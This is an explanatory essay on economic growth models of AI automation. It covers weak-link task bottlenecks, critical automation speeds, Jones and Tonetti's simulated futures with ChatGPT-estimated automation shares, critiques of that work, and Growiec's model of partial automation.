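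Completely automating research isn't sufficient to cause an explosion in growth if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Under the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, each pass through the loop from technology to output to research would be only a third as strong as the last, so automating research alone would not cause an explosion.

Automating the production of goods as well changes this, because output then also rises with capital. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with the Bloom estimate, growth explodes if a 1% increase in capital raises output by more than 0.68%. If every task is automated, that increase should raise output by 1%, unless a fixed input such as land limits production. Aghion and colleagues discuss other limits that could apply even then, including the laws of physics.

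### One leftover task

"Every task" means something slightly different in a model with a list of separate tasks than in one with a continuous range. With a list, a single task left to people limits output. If people keep one of ten equally important tasks, β is 0.9 and, at σ = 0.5, unlimited capital can raise output to at most 100 times what the workers would produce alone. The limit is 10,000 times with 100 tasks and a million times with 1,000. If the last task is not done at all, output is zero in all three cases.

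Jones compares production to a chain, in which making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may have only modest effects. If σ = 0.3 and workers stay in their current tasks, this would multiply output by about 2.3. Even a single remaining weak link would still limit output.

In a continuous range, a single task has no length, like a point on a line, so changing it doesn't change an average over the whole range. If machines do every task but one, β is exactly 1 and output is A × K, even if nobody ever does the last task. Jones and Tonetti write that total output can be no larger than the output of the weakest link, and acknowledge in a footnote that strictly this holds only for a discrete number of tasks.

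In one scenario, machines can never do the single hardest task, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth still explodes in some versions of this scenario, because a single task has zero weight in the model and cannot hold the economy back by itself.

Real production has a finite number of steps, so a list of tasks is more accurate than a continuous range. An aircraft with everything except a working fuel pump doesn't fly. Economists use the continuous range because it makes the mathematics easier, and the two versions give nearly the same answers until only one or two tasks are left for people.

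Even with a list, the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for 100 tasks in the car industry, so the last one would be 1% of the total. Suppose that task is inspecting finished cars, and it consists of ten equally important steps. If machines take over nine of the steps, people are left with 0.1% of the work, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 10,000 to a million, even though the factory would still produce no finished cars without the inspectors.

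## How long an almost fully automated economy behaves like a fully automated one

Output hardly changes on the day machines take over the last task. The next table shows an economy with σ = 0.5, A = 1 and 1,000 units of capital per worker, enough to do the work of 1,000 people in the automated tasks.

| Automated share β | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93 | 86 |
| 0.968 | 510 | 266 |
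| 0.99 | 926 | 86 |
| 0.999 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | No work left |

Output rises steeply until 99.9% of tasks are automated, then falls by a single unit. As in the earlier example with four units of capital, automation raises output only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. At β = 0.999 the two amounts are almost equal, at 1,001 and 1,000 units. Automating the remaining tasks leaves the workers idle, so the economy loses the one unit that each of them could have added.

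Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, remove this fall by letting workers do automated tasks as well. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can.) When there are more than enough workers for the human tasks, some do automated tasks alongside the machines. Output is then A × (K + L), or 1,001 in the example, and further automation does not change it.

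Once β passes K/(K + L), the economy produces exactly what a fully automated one would, although a few tasks still need people. With 1,000 units of capital per worker, this threshold is just above 99.9%. The threshold does not depend on σ. Past it, every task gets the same amount of work, so none is a weak link, however badly one task substitutes for another.

Wages change much more than output over the last few tasks, but they finish falling before the last task is automated. Korinek and Suh show that with a fixed amount of capital, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. In the example, the wage peaks at 266 when machines do 96.8% of the tasks. After that, workers crowd into so few tasks that each extra worker adds little, and by 99.9% the wage has fallen to about 1, the same as the return on a machine. In one of Korinek and Suh's own cases, with σ = 0.2 and ten units of capital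 per worker, total wages fall by about 85% as the automated share rises from roughly 83% to 91%.

### Two limits in a different order

If output is continuous in β, the abrupt change at 100% must come from letting capital grow without limit before β reaches 1. The next table shows yearly output per unit of capital when workers do only the human tasks, again with σ = 0.5 and A = 1.

| Capital per worker | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 1 |
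|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Along any row, output per unit of capital approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Down any column except the last, it approaches zero. Written as limits, with A = 1:

- fix K, let β go to 1, and then let K grow without limit: Y/K tends to 1
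- fix β below 1, let K grow without limit, and then let β go to 1: Y/K tends to 0

An economy that is 99% automated differs in kind from a fully automated one in its very long-run growth, but not in how much it would produce this year.

It is easy to confuse raising β at fixed capital with raising β while capital grows. Korinek and Suh state in one lemma that growth tends to the AK rate if β approaches 1 over time, but their proof takes β to 1 in the production function with capital fixed. If capital grows fast enough while β rises, the human tasks never stop mattering. A later proposition in the same paper allows for this and gives a lower growth rate when automation is slow.

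### When people become the binding constraint

The columns show that a given automated share can look complete with little capital and badly incomplete with a lot. The switch happens around the point where the two terms in the production function are equal. For σ = 0.5 the terms are β²/K and (1−β)²/L. Setting them equal and solving for K/L gives (β/(1−β))², and the same steps for any σ below 1 give

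**capital per worker at which people become the binding constraint = (β/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))**

At this point capital and labour each earn half of income. With σ = 0.5, output is also half of the ceiling. Past this point, a 1% increase in workers raises output more than a 1% increase in machines.

With σ = 0.5, people become the scarcer input at 81 units of capital per worker if β is 0.9, at 9,801 units if β is 0.99, and at about a million if β is 0.999. An economy with β = 0.99 goes through three stages as it saves. Up to 99 units of capital per worker, it can produce exactly as much as a fully automated economy if workers help with the automated tasks. Between 99 and 9,801 units, it gradually falls behind, though machines are still the scarcer input. Beyond 9,801 units, people are the scarcer input, and further saving adds less and less to output.

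A lower σ shortens the middle stage. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, people become the binding constraint in a 99% automated economy at about 710 units per worker instead of 9,801. At σ = 0.7, the figure is about 4.5 million.

### The years that each extra bit of automation adds

These amounts of capital translate into time if the growth rate is known. Cutting the remaining share of tasks to a tenth, from 1% to 0.1% for example, multiplies the capital an economy can use before people hold it back by about 10^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 that is a factor of a hundred. If capital grows at a steady rate, the extra time needed to build it up is

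**extra years ≈ ln(10) / ((1−σ) × growth rate)**

where ln(10), the natural logarithm of 10, is about 2.3. With σ = 0.5 and capital growing at 10% a year, each tenfold cut in the remaining share adds about 46 years during which the economy behaves much like a fully automated one. At 100% growth it adds less than five. With σ = 0.3 the figures are 33 years and a little over three.

The formula is approximate because growth falls below the fully automated rate before people become the constraint. As a check, the table below gives output growth rates calculated along the whole path. Each economy starts with 1,000 units of capital per worker, invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its capital a year, and A stays at 1.

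| Years from the start | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 14.4% | 15.0% | 15% |
| 40 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 14.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 12.7% | 15% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 15% |

Growth falls to half of the fully automated rate after about 10 years if 99% of tasks are automated, 42 years if 99.9% are, and 73 years if 99.99% are. Each tenfold cut in the share of tasks not automated adds roughly 31 years, as the formula predicts for 15% growth.

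The formula predicts the date of the slowdown less accurately. An economy with β = 0.99 would need 15 years to go from 1,000 to 9,801 units of capital if it kept growing at 15% a year. It takes 24 years instead, and by then output is growing at only 2.6% a year, because the shortage of people slows saving long before it becomes the main constraint.

For a couple of decades, a 99.9% automated economy would be very hard to tell from a fully automated one. After 20 years its output is only 3% lower, but after 40 years it produces a little over half as much, and after 60 years a fifteenth as much. The remaining 0.1% of tasks don't change in that time, but machines become so plentiful that those tasks go from barely affecting output to largely determining it. In the calibrated futures from Jones and Tonetti's more detailed model, growth also explodes only once machines take over the last weak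 links.

As machines improve and growth speeds up, a small remaining share of human work takes less time to matter. In the earlier example where A improves by 1% a year and machines make all goods, cutting the remaining share tenfold would delay this by about 13 years once growth reaches 36%, but by only 6 once it reaches 76%.

### Approaching 100% without reaching it

So far β has stayed fixed while capital grew. If β also rises towards 1, the outcome depends on how fast it rises relative to capital.

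On the path that Aghion and colleagues describe, machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks each year, and neither limit dominates. Although β tends to 1, growth settles at 2% a year (if θ is 1%) and the capital share at about a third, both far from their values at β = 1.

The capital share stays at a third because capital and β rise together. In steady growth, an economy that invests a fraction s of its output holds s/(g + δ) years of output as capital, where g is now the growth rate of output. With s = 20%, g = 2% and δ = 5%, that is about 2.9 years. With σ = 0.5 and A = 1, the capital share is 1 divided by this number, or 35%, once β is close to 1. On this path, an economy at β = 0.99 has about 19,000 units of capital per worker, twice the amount at which people become the binding constraint. By the time β reaches 0.999, some 230 years later, capital per worker is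 a hundred times larger, but so is that amount, because people have fewer tasks left to do.

If people on this path suddenly automated everything when β was 0.999, output would nearly triple. Stopping at 0.9999 would still bring output to 98% of the fully automated level, so the gain is spread over the last thousandth of tasks, not just the last one.

Korinek and Suh explain why automation might follow such a path. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to think of as the computation a machine needs to do them, and suppose that the most complex task machines can handle rises exponentially, roughly as computing power does. If the complexity of human work has no upper limit and very complex tasks become rarer in a regular way, each doubling of computing power automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain can do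 only so much computation, machines reach β = 1 on a definite date. The two cases could look similar for decades, since they differ only in the hardest tasks.

Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, drop Aghion and colleagues' requirement that machines never improve at the tasks they already do. In their model the capital share equals β/Z, where Z is an index of machines' average productivity across all automated tasks. Automation raises the capital share, and better machines lower it through Baumol's cost disease. If β and Z grow at the same rate, the capital share stays constant and output per person grows at the automation rate divided by 1−σ, as on Aghion and colleagues' path.

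This balance requires Z to stop growing eventually. If the capital share is one third, Z can rise only from 2.7 to 2.97 while β rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and it can never pass 3. Z is an average, and newly automated tasks pull it down, so it can level off even if existing machines improve at a constant rate forever. Jones and Liu suppose that people automate the easy tasks first, so each new kind of machine starts out worse at its task than the last one did. Rising wages make even a poor machine worth buying. Jones and Liu compare the path with Zeno's paradox, in which a traveller takes infinitely many steps and never finishes a journey of finite length.

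Jones and Liu also use the model to interpret US data from 1947 to 2019. Automation and machine quality moved at broadly similar rates until the early 1990s, which fits balanced growth. Between 2000 and 2010, automation surged while the index of machine quality fell. But Jones and Liu infer both series from two observed ones, output per hour and the labour share, so the model is bound to match the data and the exercise doesn't test it.

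Trammell and Korinek give a reason to doubt that an economy could stay on such a path forever. If machines that do all work can be built at some finite cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Suppose a machine for the last tasks costs a thousand times as much as the workers it would replace. If wages grow 2% a year and the machine's cost stays the same, it becomes worth buying after about 345 years. The path can continue forever only if there are always tasks that cost still more to automate, with no upper limit on that cost.

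### The speed at which the last tasks stop mattering

How quickly people automate also decides whether the leftover tasks ever hold the economy back. At an automation rate of θ, the remaining share falls to a tenth of its size every ln(10)/θ years. Each tenfold cut adds ln(10)/((1−σ) × growth rate) years before people become the binding constraint. If the cuts come more often than the economy uses up those years, the constraint keeps receding and capital never catches up with it. Comparing the two times gives

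**critical speed of automation = (1−σ) × (sA − δ)**

where sA − δ is the growth rate of a fully automated economy. This is the general form of the result that Aghion and colleagues credit to Restrepo.

In the running example, the required rate is the 7.5% a year mentioned earlier, which cuts the remaining share tenfold every 31 years. If σ is 0.3, the required rate is 10.5%, because automation has to be faster when weak links hold back output more.

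Korinek and Suh find a second critical speed, sA − δ, that matters for wages. Above it, machines are scarce even relative to workers, and people earn no more than a machine would. The next table gives long-run values for the same example as before.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Growth of output | Growth of wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
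| 7.5% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 100% |
| 15% or more | 15% | 0% | 100% |

Wages grow fastest when automation proceeds at the critical speed of 7.5%. Faster automation slows wage growth and adds nothing to long-run output growth, because saving then limits it. At an automation speed of 10%, wages still grow by 10% a year, but output grows by 15%, so workers become richer while their share of income shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh state that the labour share tends to one, but their proof gives zero.)

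In their calibration the two speeds are 9% and 18% a year, but those numbers depend heavily on saving. The fully automated economy grows at 18% because people invest 56% of output. If they invested 20%, as in the running example, investment would only just replace worn-out capital, since A is 0.5 in this calibration and a tenth of capital wears out each year. Full automation would then bring no long-run growth.

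Past automation seems to have been much slower than the critical speed. Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates of the automated share imply that people automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year between 1950 and 2023. In the example, that rate would have to more than quadruple before the remaining tasks stopped mattering.

Whether AI could do this depends on how many more tasks each improvement lets it automate. If Korinek and Suh are right that computation is what limits automation, and the relevant computing power doubles every two years, each doubling would have to automate about 14% of the remaining tasks to reach 7.5% a year. They also cite evidence that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every six months. At that pace, 4% per doubling would be enough. But nobody has measured how the hardest tasks are distributed, and more computing power for training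 doesn't translate directly into the ability to do more complex tasks, especially physical ones.

Models that explain the speed of automation, instead of assuming it, give different results. Aghion and colleagues write that the result would depend on the details of how research leads to automation, which economists know too little about. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where the use of data drives automation, the spread of automation outweighs Baumol's cost disease even when tasks are complements, and the capital share tends to 100%. In Jones and Liu's model, the two can stay in balance forever.

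The critical speed also rises with A. If technology keeps improving, a fully automated economy could grow faster and faster, and the speed of automation needed to keep up with it rises without limit. An economy that automates 10% of its remaining tasks each year is above the critical speed when A is 1 but falls below it once A reaches 1.25, which takes about 22 years if A improves by 1% a year. People eventually become the binding constraint again, and growth settles at 21% a year, while the growth rate of a fully automated economy would keep rising.

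## Simulated futures with and without the last tasks automated

The examples so far use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Jones and Tonetti take most of their numbers from US history since 1950. They run a task-based model forward twice, once with machines taking over every task and once with people keeping 3% of them.

Their numbers have changed from draft to draft. One draft dates from January 2026 and another from 29 March, and Jones showed revised simulations in a talk at Stanford on 1 May. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version, Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, as a working paper on 23 November. Unless dated otherwise, the figures below come from the March draft, which sets out the model in full. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, according to the author's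 note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay.

### Counting automated tasks with a chatbot

Official statistics cover output, capital, hours and incomes, but nobody records how many tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT instead. For each of five industries (farming, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) and for the private business sector as a whole, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do. In a second query, they asked what percentage of each task machines did in various years. The automated share β is the simple average of these percentages across the list.

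They then calculate the automation rate, the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It is 1.7% for the private business sector, 1.6% for retail and 4.2% for computers.

The automation rate shows how fast machines must have improved. The term that multiplies labour grew by 2.3% a year. Automation raises this term by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and all other progress. Productivity growth, the growth left over after counting capital and labour, was still 1.2% a year. Only 35% of income went to machines, so they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

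This is a minimum, assuming that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

How much past growth came from automation depends on how its contribution is defined. A farm switches to a threshing machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the workers, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the workers hardly do. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti imagine that automation stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would then have been lost. In January, Jones and Tonetti had estimated that essentially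 all of it would have been lost. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk in February, credits automation with around half of past economic growth.

### How far the measurement can be trusted

The next table shows how the results for the private business sector change with other values of σ, and with an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT's.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
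|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress of people, plus all other progress (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Yearly lead of machines over people, in points (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

(A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.)

The main result holds for any of these values of σ, but not if the automation rate is halved, because a very small lead of machines over people is then enough to explain the data. In software, the minimum lead becomes negative.

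That makes the ChatGPT estimates the weakest part of the exercise. In January Jones and Tonetti warned in a disclaimer that these estimates were the key "weak link" in their results, and they put machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector. By March the smallest lead was 3 points. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. The instructions also need review, because in the one for motor vehicles they ask ChatGPT to take account of the fraction of farms that had automated each task.

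### An unlimited supply of some tasks

Before running the model forward, Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen today if machines did some tasks in unlimited amounts. With σ below 1, those tasks drop out of the average in the production function, and only the others still limit output. If the tasks earned a fraction s of all income beforehand, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

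The 18% gain from unlimited cognitive work is calculated with s at one third. Workers receive about two thirds of US income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. Even at σ = 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would make output only 3.4 times as high.

This calculation assumes that the accountants and programmers stop working rather than change jobs. If they moved into the remaining human tasks, each of those tasks would get twice as much labour, and the same CES formula would give a rise of 48% at σ = 0.3 instead of 18%.

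The gap between the 3.6-fold and 72-fold gains from automating 95% of tasks has the same cause. The exponent on 20 is σ/(1−σ) if workers stay where they are and 1/(1−σ) if they move. Workers move in the simulations of the future, so the 18% and 3.6-fold figures are poor guides to what full use of AI would do over decades.

The same formula also applies when machines get worse at a task. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports from the economists' recent working paper that if the tasks that make up 1% of the economy become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1%, but if they become one-tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68%.

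The second figure suggests that Jones and Tonetti have lowered σ. The formula gives a fall of 39% at σ = 0.3 and 68% at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.2, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only 11%. Both values are compatible with published estimates of substitution between capital and labour, which set an upper limit on σ.

### Three endings for the same history

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that improves machines and people. When the stock grows by 1%, machines get 4.1% better at each task they can do, and people get 0.5% better. Research uses a fixed fraction of output, so automating the production of goods also automates research. A 1% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of 1%, in line with the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. The investment and wear rates are the same as in the earlier examples, and the population grows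 by 1% a year.

Some tasks are harder for machines than others. Jones and Tonetti choose a curve for this difficulty that reproduces, as closely as possible, the capital share and their estimates of β in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. But the history of tasks that machines have taken over can't reveal how hard the last few will be, so they try three endings:

- Machines can do even the hardest task, and they take it over once wages are high enough.
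- Machines are useless at the very hardest task, but they get arbitrarily close to it, so the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.
- People keep 3% of tasks for ever.

Each future, with and without the last tasks automated, is simulated at two rates of machine improvement. People improve by 0.5% a year in both cases. In the first, machines improve at the pace estimated for the whole private business sector, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people.

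| | Machines improve as in the whole private sector | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task | Growth explodes, some time after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| The remaining share shrinks for ever | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| People keep 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

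In the long run, income becomes infinite if every task is automated and nearly stagnates if 3% of tasks are left to people, but leaving those tasks to people makes almost no difference for decades. In the slower runs, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises in all of them because automation and research speed each other up, but it is still below 3% a year in 2080. In 2060, income per person is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth.

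The paths stay together because the economy starts far below its final ceiling. People did 19% of tasks in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's count. With σ = 0.3, moving all the workers from those tasks into the last 3% multiplies the ceiling by 14. Output in 2023 was also about a fifth below that year's ceiling, so income per person can rise about 18-fold before the last 3% of tasks stop it, even if people never get better at them. That would take about 116 years at 2.5% growth and 30 years at 10%.

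In the faster runs, income per person grows by 4.2% a year at the start in 2020, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. The US economy was not actually growing that fast in 2020, so the dates are best read as years after machines everywhere start to improve as computers do. Income becomes infinite nearly 40 years after that.

The estimates for the next few decades have moved both up and down between versions:

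| Version | Slower runs: income above trend in 2060 | Faster runs: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 19% | None reported |
| March 2026 draft | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 talk | 15% | 13.0% |

In the May talk, Jones called the faster set "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In that set, growth starts at 4.7%, and by 2050 income per person is 23.5 times what it would be on the old trend, compared with 7.4 times in March.

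### Explosive growth with the last task undone

Growth can explode in these simulations even if machines never do the hardest task, because a single task has no weight in a continuous range. Whether it does depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It plays the same part as G in the Cobb–Douglas economy with automated research, where each trip round the loop from output to research and back added more than the last if G was above 1. For the ending in which the remaining share shrinks for ever,

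Φ = λ/(1−φ) × [θₗ + S/(1−S) × θₖ]

As before, λ measures how much extra research adds and φ whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones. Here λ = 1 and φ = −2, so the first factor is one third. The next two numbers, θₗ = 0.5 and θₖ = 4.13, are the percentage improvements in people and machines from 1% more ideas. S is the capital share, which settles at about 36%.

In the slower runs, the brackets come to 2.86 and Φ to 0.95. Suppose output rises by 1%. The extra research eventually adds a third of 1% to the stock of ideas, and better machines, better workers and more capital then raise output by another 0.95%. Each round is slightly smaller than the one before, so growth doesn't explode. It settles at

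Φ × n/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. With n = 1% this gives the 19% in the table. The result is extremely sensitive, since Φ = 0.9 would give 9% and Φ = 0.98 would give 49%.

In the faster runs, θₖ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06, so growth explodes. The capital share stays at about 36% while this happens, so workers still receive almost two thirds of a rapidly growing income. The share of tasks not yet automated shrinks faster and faster, and the weak links disappear before they can hold output back. This is the same race between automation and capital as in the critical speed calculation, except that here automation accelerates by itself.

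Growth explodes if machines take over every task, and it can also explode short of full automation if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero fast enough. It can't explode if people keep some fixed share of tasks, however small.

(The March draft contains what looks like a slip. S equals 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ describes how steeply machines' ability falls off towards the hardest tasks, and the draft gives μ as 3.46. That would make S 41% and Φ 1.13, so the slower runs would explode as well. The published 36% and 0.95 follow if μ is 3.93, which Jones and Tonetti list as the other parameter of the same curve. They have probably swapped the two in print.)

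Jones and Tonetti also give a rough way of reading Φ off the data:

Φ ≈ [people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth of total output

With values of 0.5%, 1.7% and 3%, Φ is 0.88 at σ = 0.2, 0.98 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. It passes 1 at a σ of about 0.32. If ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two, Φ is 0.57. An economy that follows the past pattern of automation is too close to the threshold to tell which side it is on.

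Growth may not explode soon after the threshold is passed. For the faster runs, Jones and Tonetti first make a simple estimate by assuming that income grows in proportion to a power Φ of itself. This puts the explosion 1/((Φ−1) × 4.2%) = 23 years after the start. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, and they attribute the delay to the weak links.

### Criticism from people who expect faster growth

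*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to the January draft. Coey accepts the work on past growth but doubts that the model will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy soon, because nothing in it is specific to AI. He suggests five changes.

He would let researchers in the model aim at bottlenecks. In the model, each new idea improves all machines by the same percentage, whereas in practice companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. If research works that way, machines would improve faster at the hard tasks than the model allows. But the hard tasks may be the ones that money hasn't solved so far. Driverless cars attracted plenty of money and researchers, yet Jones points out in his talks that they have taken more than 20 years since the robot car race of 2005.

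Coey would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas, which would let the economy have several kinds of ideas, each growing at its own speed. The loop in the model runs through the whole economy, from ideas to machines to output to research, so it can't show AI systems quickly improving their own successors.

GATE, a model that the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, comes closer to this. In it, companies decide how much to spend on chips and AI research, and the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do. A surge of investment in AI therefore directly raises the share of tasks that are automated, while in Jones and Tonetti's model it would have to work through the general stock of ideas. Jones and Tonetti name GATE among the works that show explosive growth is possible, and describe their own contribution as measuring automation from industry data.

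Coey's third point is that λ and φ may not stay fixed if AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. In the slower runs, Φ passes 1 if φ rises from −2 to just −1.86. But on a rough calculation, even φ = −1.5 would put the explosion more than a century away, because growth starts from only 2%. AI would have to change research much more than that to matter by 2050.

His fourth suggestion is to add digital workers, a form of labour that companies can increase by investing. This would raise growth a lot if digital workers could do the bottleneck tasks. But the existing model already counts capital that can do a task as a machine, so adding digital workers would mostly be equivalent to raising β. The ceiling would remain if they still couldn't do some tasks.

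The fifth change seems to matter more for the long run. In the model, a worker or a machine does each task, never both together. If AI made people better at the tasks they keep, as a good diagnostic tool might help an electrician, people would improve faster than the 0.5% a year the model assumes. In the future where people keep 3% of tasks, that rate sets the economy's long-run growth, so improvement of 2% a year would mean long-run growth of 2% instead of 0.5%. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5% by judgement, to fit the low figures in their accounts of past growth. They argue that a graduate today, without a computer, is probably not much better at essays or mathematics than one from 1950.

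The March draft came out 18 days after Coey's post. Its simulations with faster automation address part of his complaint, that past automation may be a bad guide to AI, but its equations still include none of his five features.

In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Peter McCluskey predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The main reason is that he expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while he reads the slower runs as putting this in the 2040s or later. He points out that the data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what modern AI can do. As evidence for a change of trend, he cites the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR. Those tasks are done on a computer, so it is an extrapolation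 to apply the trend to rewiring a building, which Jones and Tonetti give as an example of work likely to stay with people for decades.

McCluskey attributes the slow growth in the simulations almost entirely to the low elasticity, which he gives as 0.2, and hardly at all to the automation rate. The rough formula for Φ doesn't support this. Starting from σ = 0.2 and an automation rate of 1.7%, raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ by about half, while raising the automation rate to 4%, roughly its level in the computer industry, more than doubles Φ.

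McCluskey is right that σ between human and machine tasks stops mattering once no bottleneck needs people. He expects other limits, such as energy, to replace those bottlenecks. But complete automation alone wouldn't produce 30% growth. The growth rate would then be sA − δ, the share of output invested times the output per unit of capital, minus depreciation, plus any gains from better machines. The simulations start with capital worth 2.5 years of output, so a unit of capital produces 0.4 units a year. With 20% of output invested and 5% of capital wearing out each year, the economy grows by 3%. To reach 30% through investment alone, a unit of capital would have to produce 1.75 units a year, more than four times as much. Cheap robots might achieve that, and people might invest more than 20%, but McCluskey doesn't say which he has in mind.

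Some economists think even Jones's fastest scenario is too fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They treat 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

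## Assumptions that create, move or remove the threshold

Jones and Tonetti's three futures differ because they make different assumptions about the hardest few tasks. The simpler models also assume that a machine does either all of a task or none of it, that the share of tasks left to people either stays fixed or approaches zero, and that nothing else becomes scarce once people are no longer part of production. Relaxing any of these assumptions can move the break at β = 1, make it unreachable or remove it.

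### Tasks with more than one part

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, builds a model in which each task has two parts. Neither part can make up for the other, but people and machines can replace each other within each part. A parcel company, for example, has to sort parcels and deliver them. A sorting machine can replace a sorter and a driverless van can replace a driver, but more sorting can't make up for a lack of delivery.

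Growiec compares a world where machines can do only one of the parts with a world where they can do both. The next table makes the same comparison for the parcel company. The elasticity of substitution between sorting and delivery is 0.5, so output is 1/(½/sorting + ½/delivery). A machine sorts as fast as a person but delivers only a quarter as fast.

| Machines per worker | Output per worker, machines only sort | Workers' share of income | Output per worker, machines can also deliver | Workers' share of income |
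|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.75 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 1.33 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 83% | 2.00 | 44% |
| 20 | 1.90 | 95% | 5.33 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 23.1 | 4% |

With less than one machine per worker, some people still sort. An extra machine then adds as much to output as an extra worker, so the two are substitutes, and the workers' share of income falls as the number of machines grows.

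When there is one machine per worker, the last person sorting switches to delivery. From then on machines only sort and people only deliver, so they are complements. Adding machines raises wages, and the workers' share of income recovers.

Once there are more than two machines per worker, sorting is so plentiful that even a slow driverless van would be worth more than another sorting machine. If machines can deliver, they start doing so, and people and machines become substitutes again, with one worker worth four machines. The wage stops rising and the workers' share falls towards zero. If machines can't deliver, output never passes 2 and the workers' share approaches 100%.

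The two worlds are identical until there are more than two machines per worker, so the invention of the driverless van changes nothing until sorting machines are common. This makes the model hard to test. Growiec and a colleague estimated that capital and labour in the US have become harder to substitute for each other since the 1980s. That fits both a world where machines will never do the last part and the early stages of a world where they will. Other estimates that Growiec cites show substitution getting easier.

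The sharp turns in the table come from assuming that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each part. Growiec relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that the turns become gradual but the long-run outcomes stay the same. For example, if the elasticity of substitution within each part is 2, wages keep growing after full automation, but only half as fast as output, so the workers' share still goes to zero.

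The two parts in Growiec's model can stand for any number of parts, with one covering everything machines can do and the other covering the rest. A task that is 95% automated therefore still limits output like a human task. For growth to stop, there must always be some essential task that machines can't finish and that is complementary to everything else. In an economy like this, the break comes when machines take over the last part of the last essential task, so the number of mostly automated tasks is a poor guide to how close it is.

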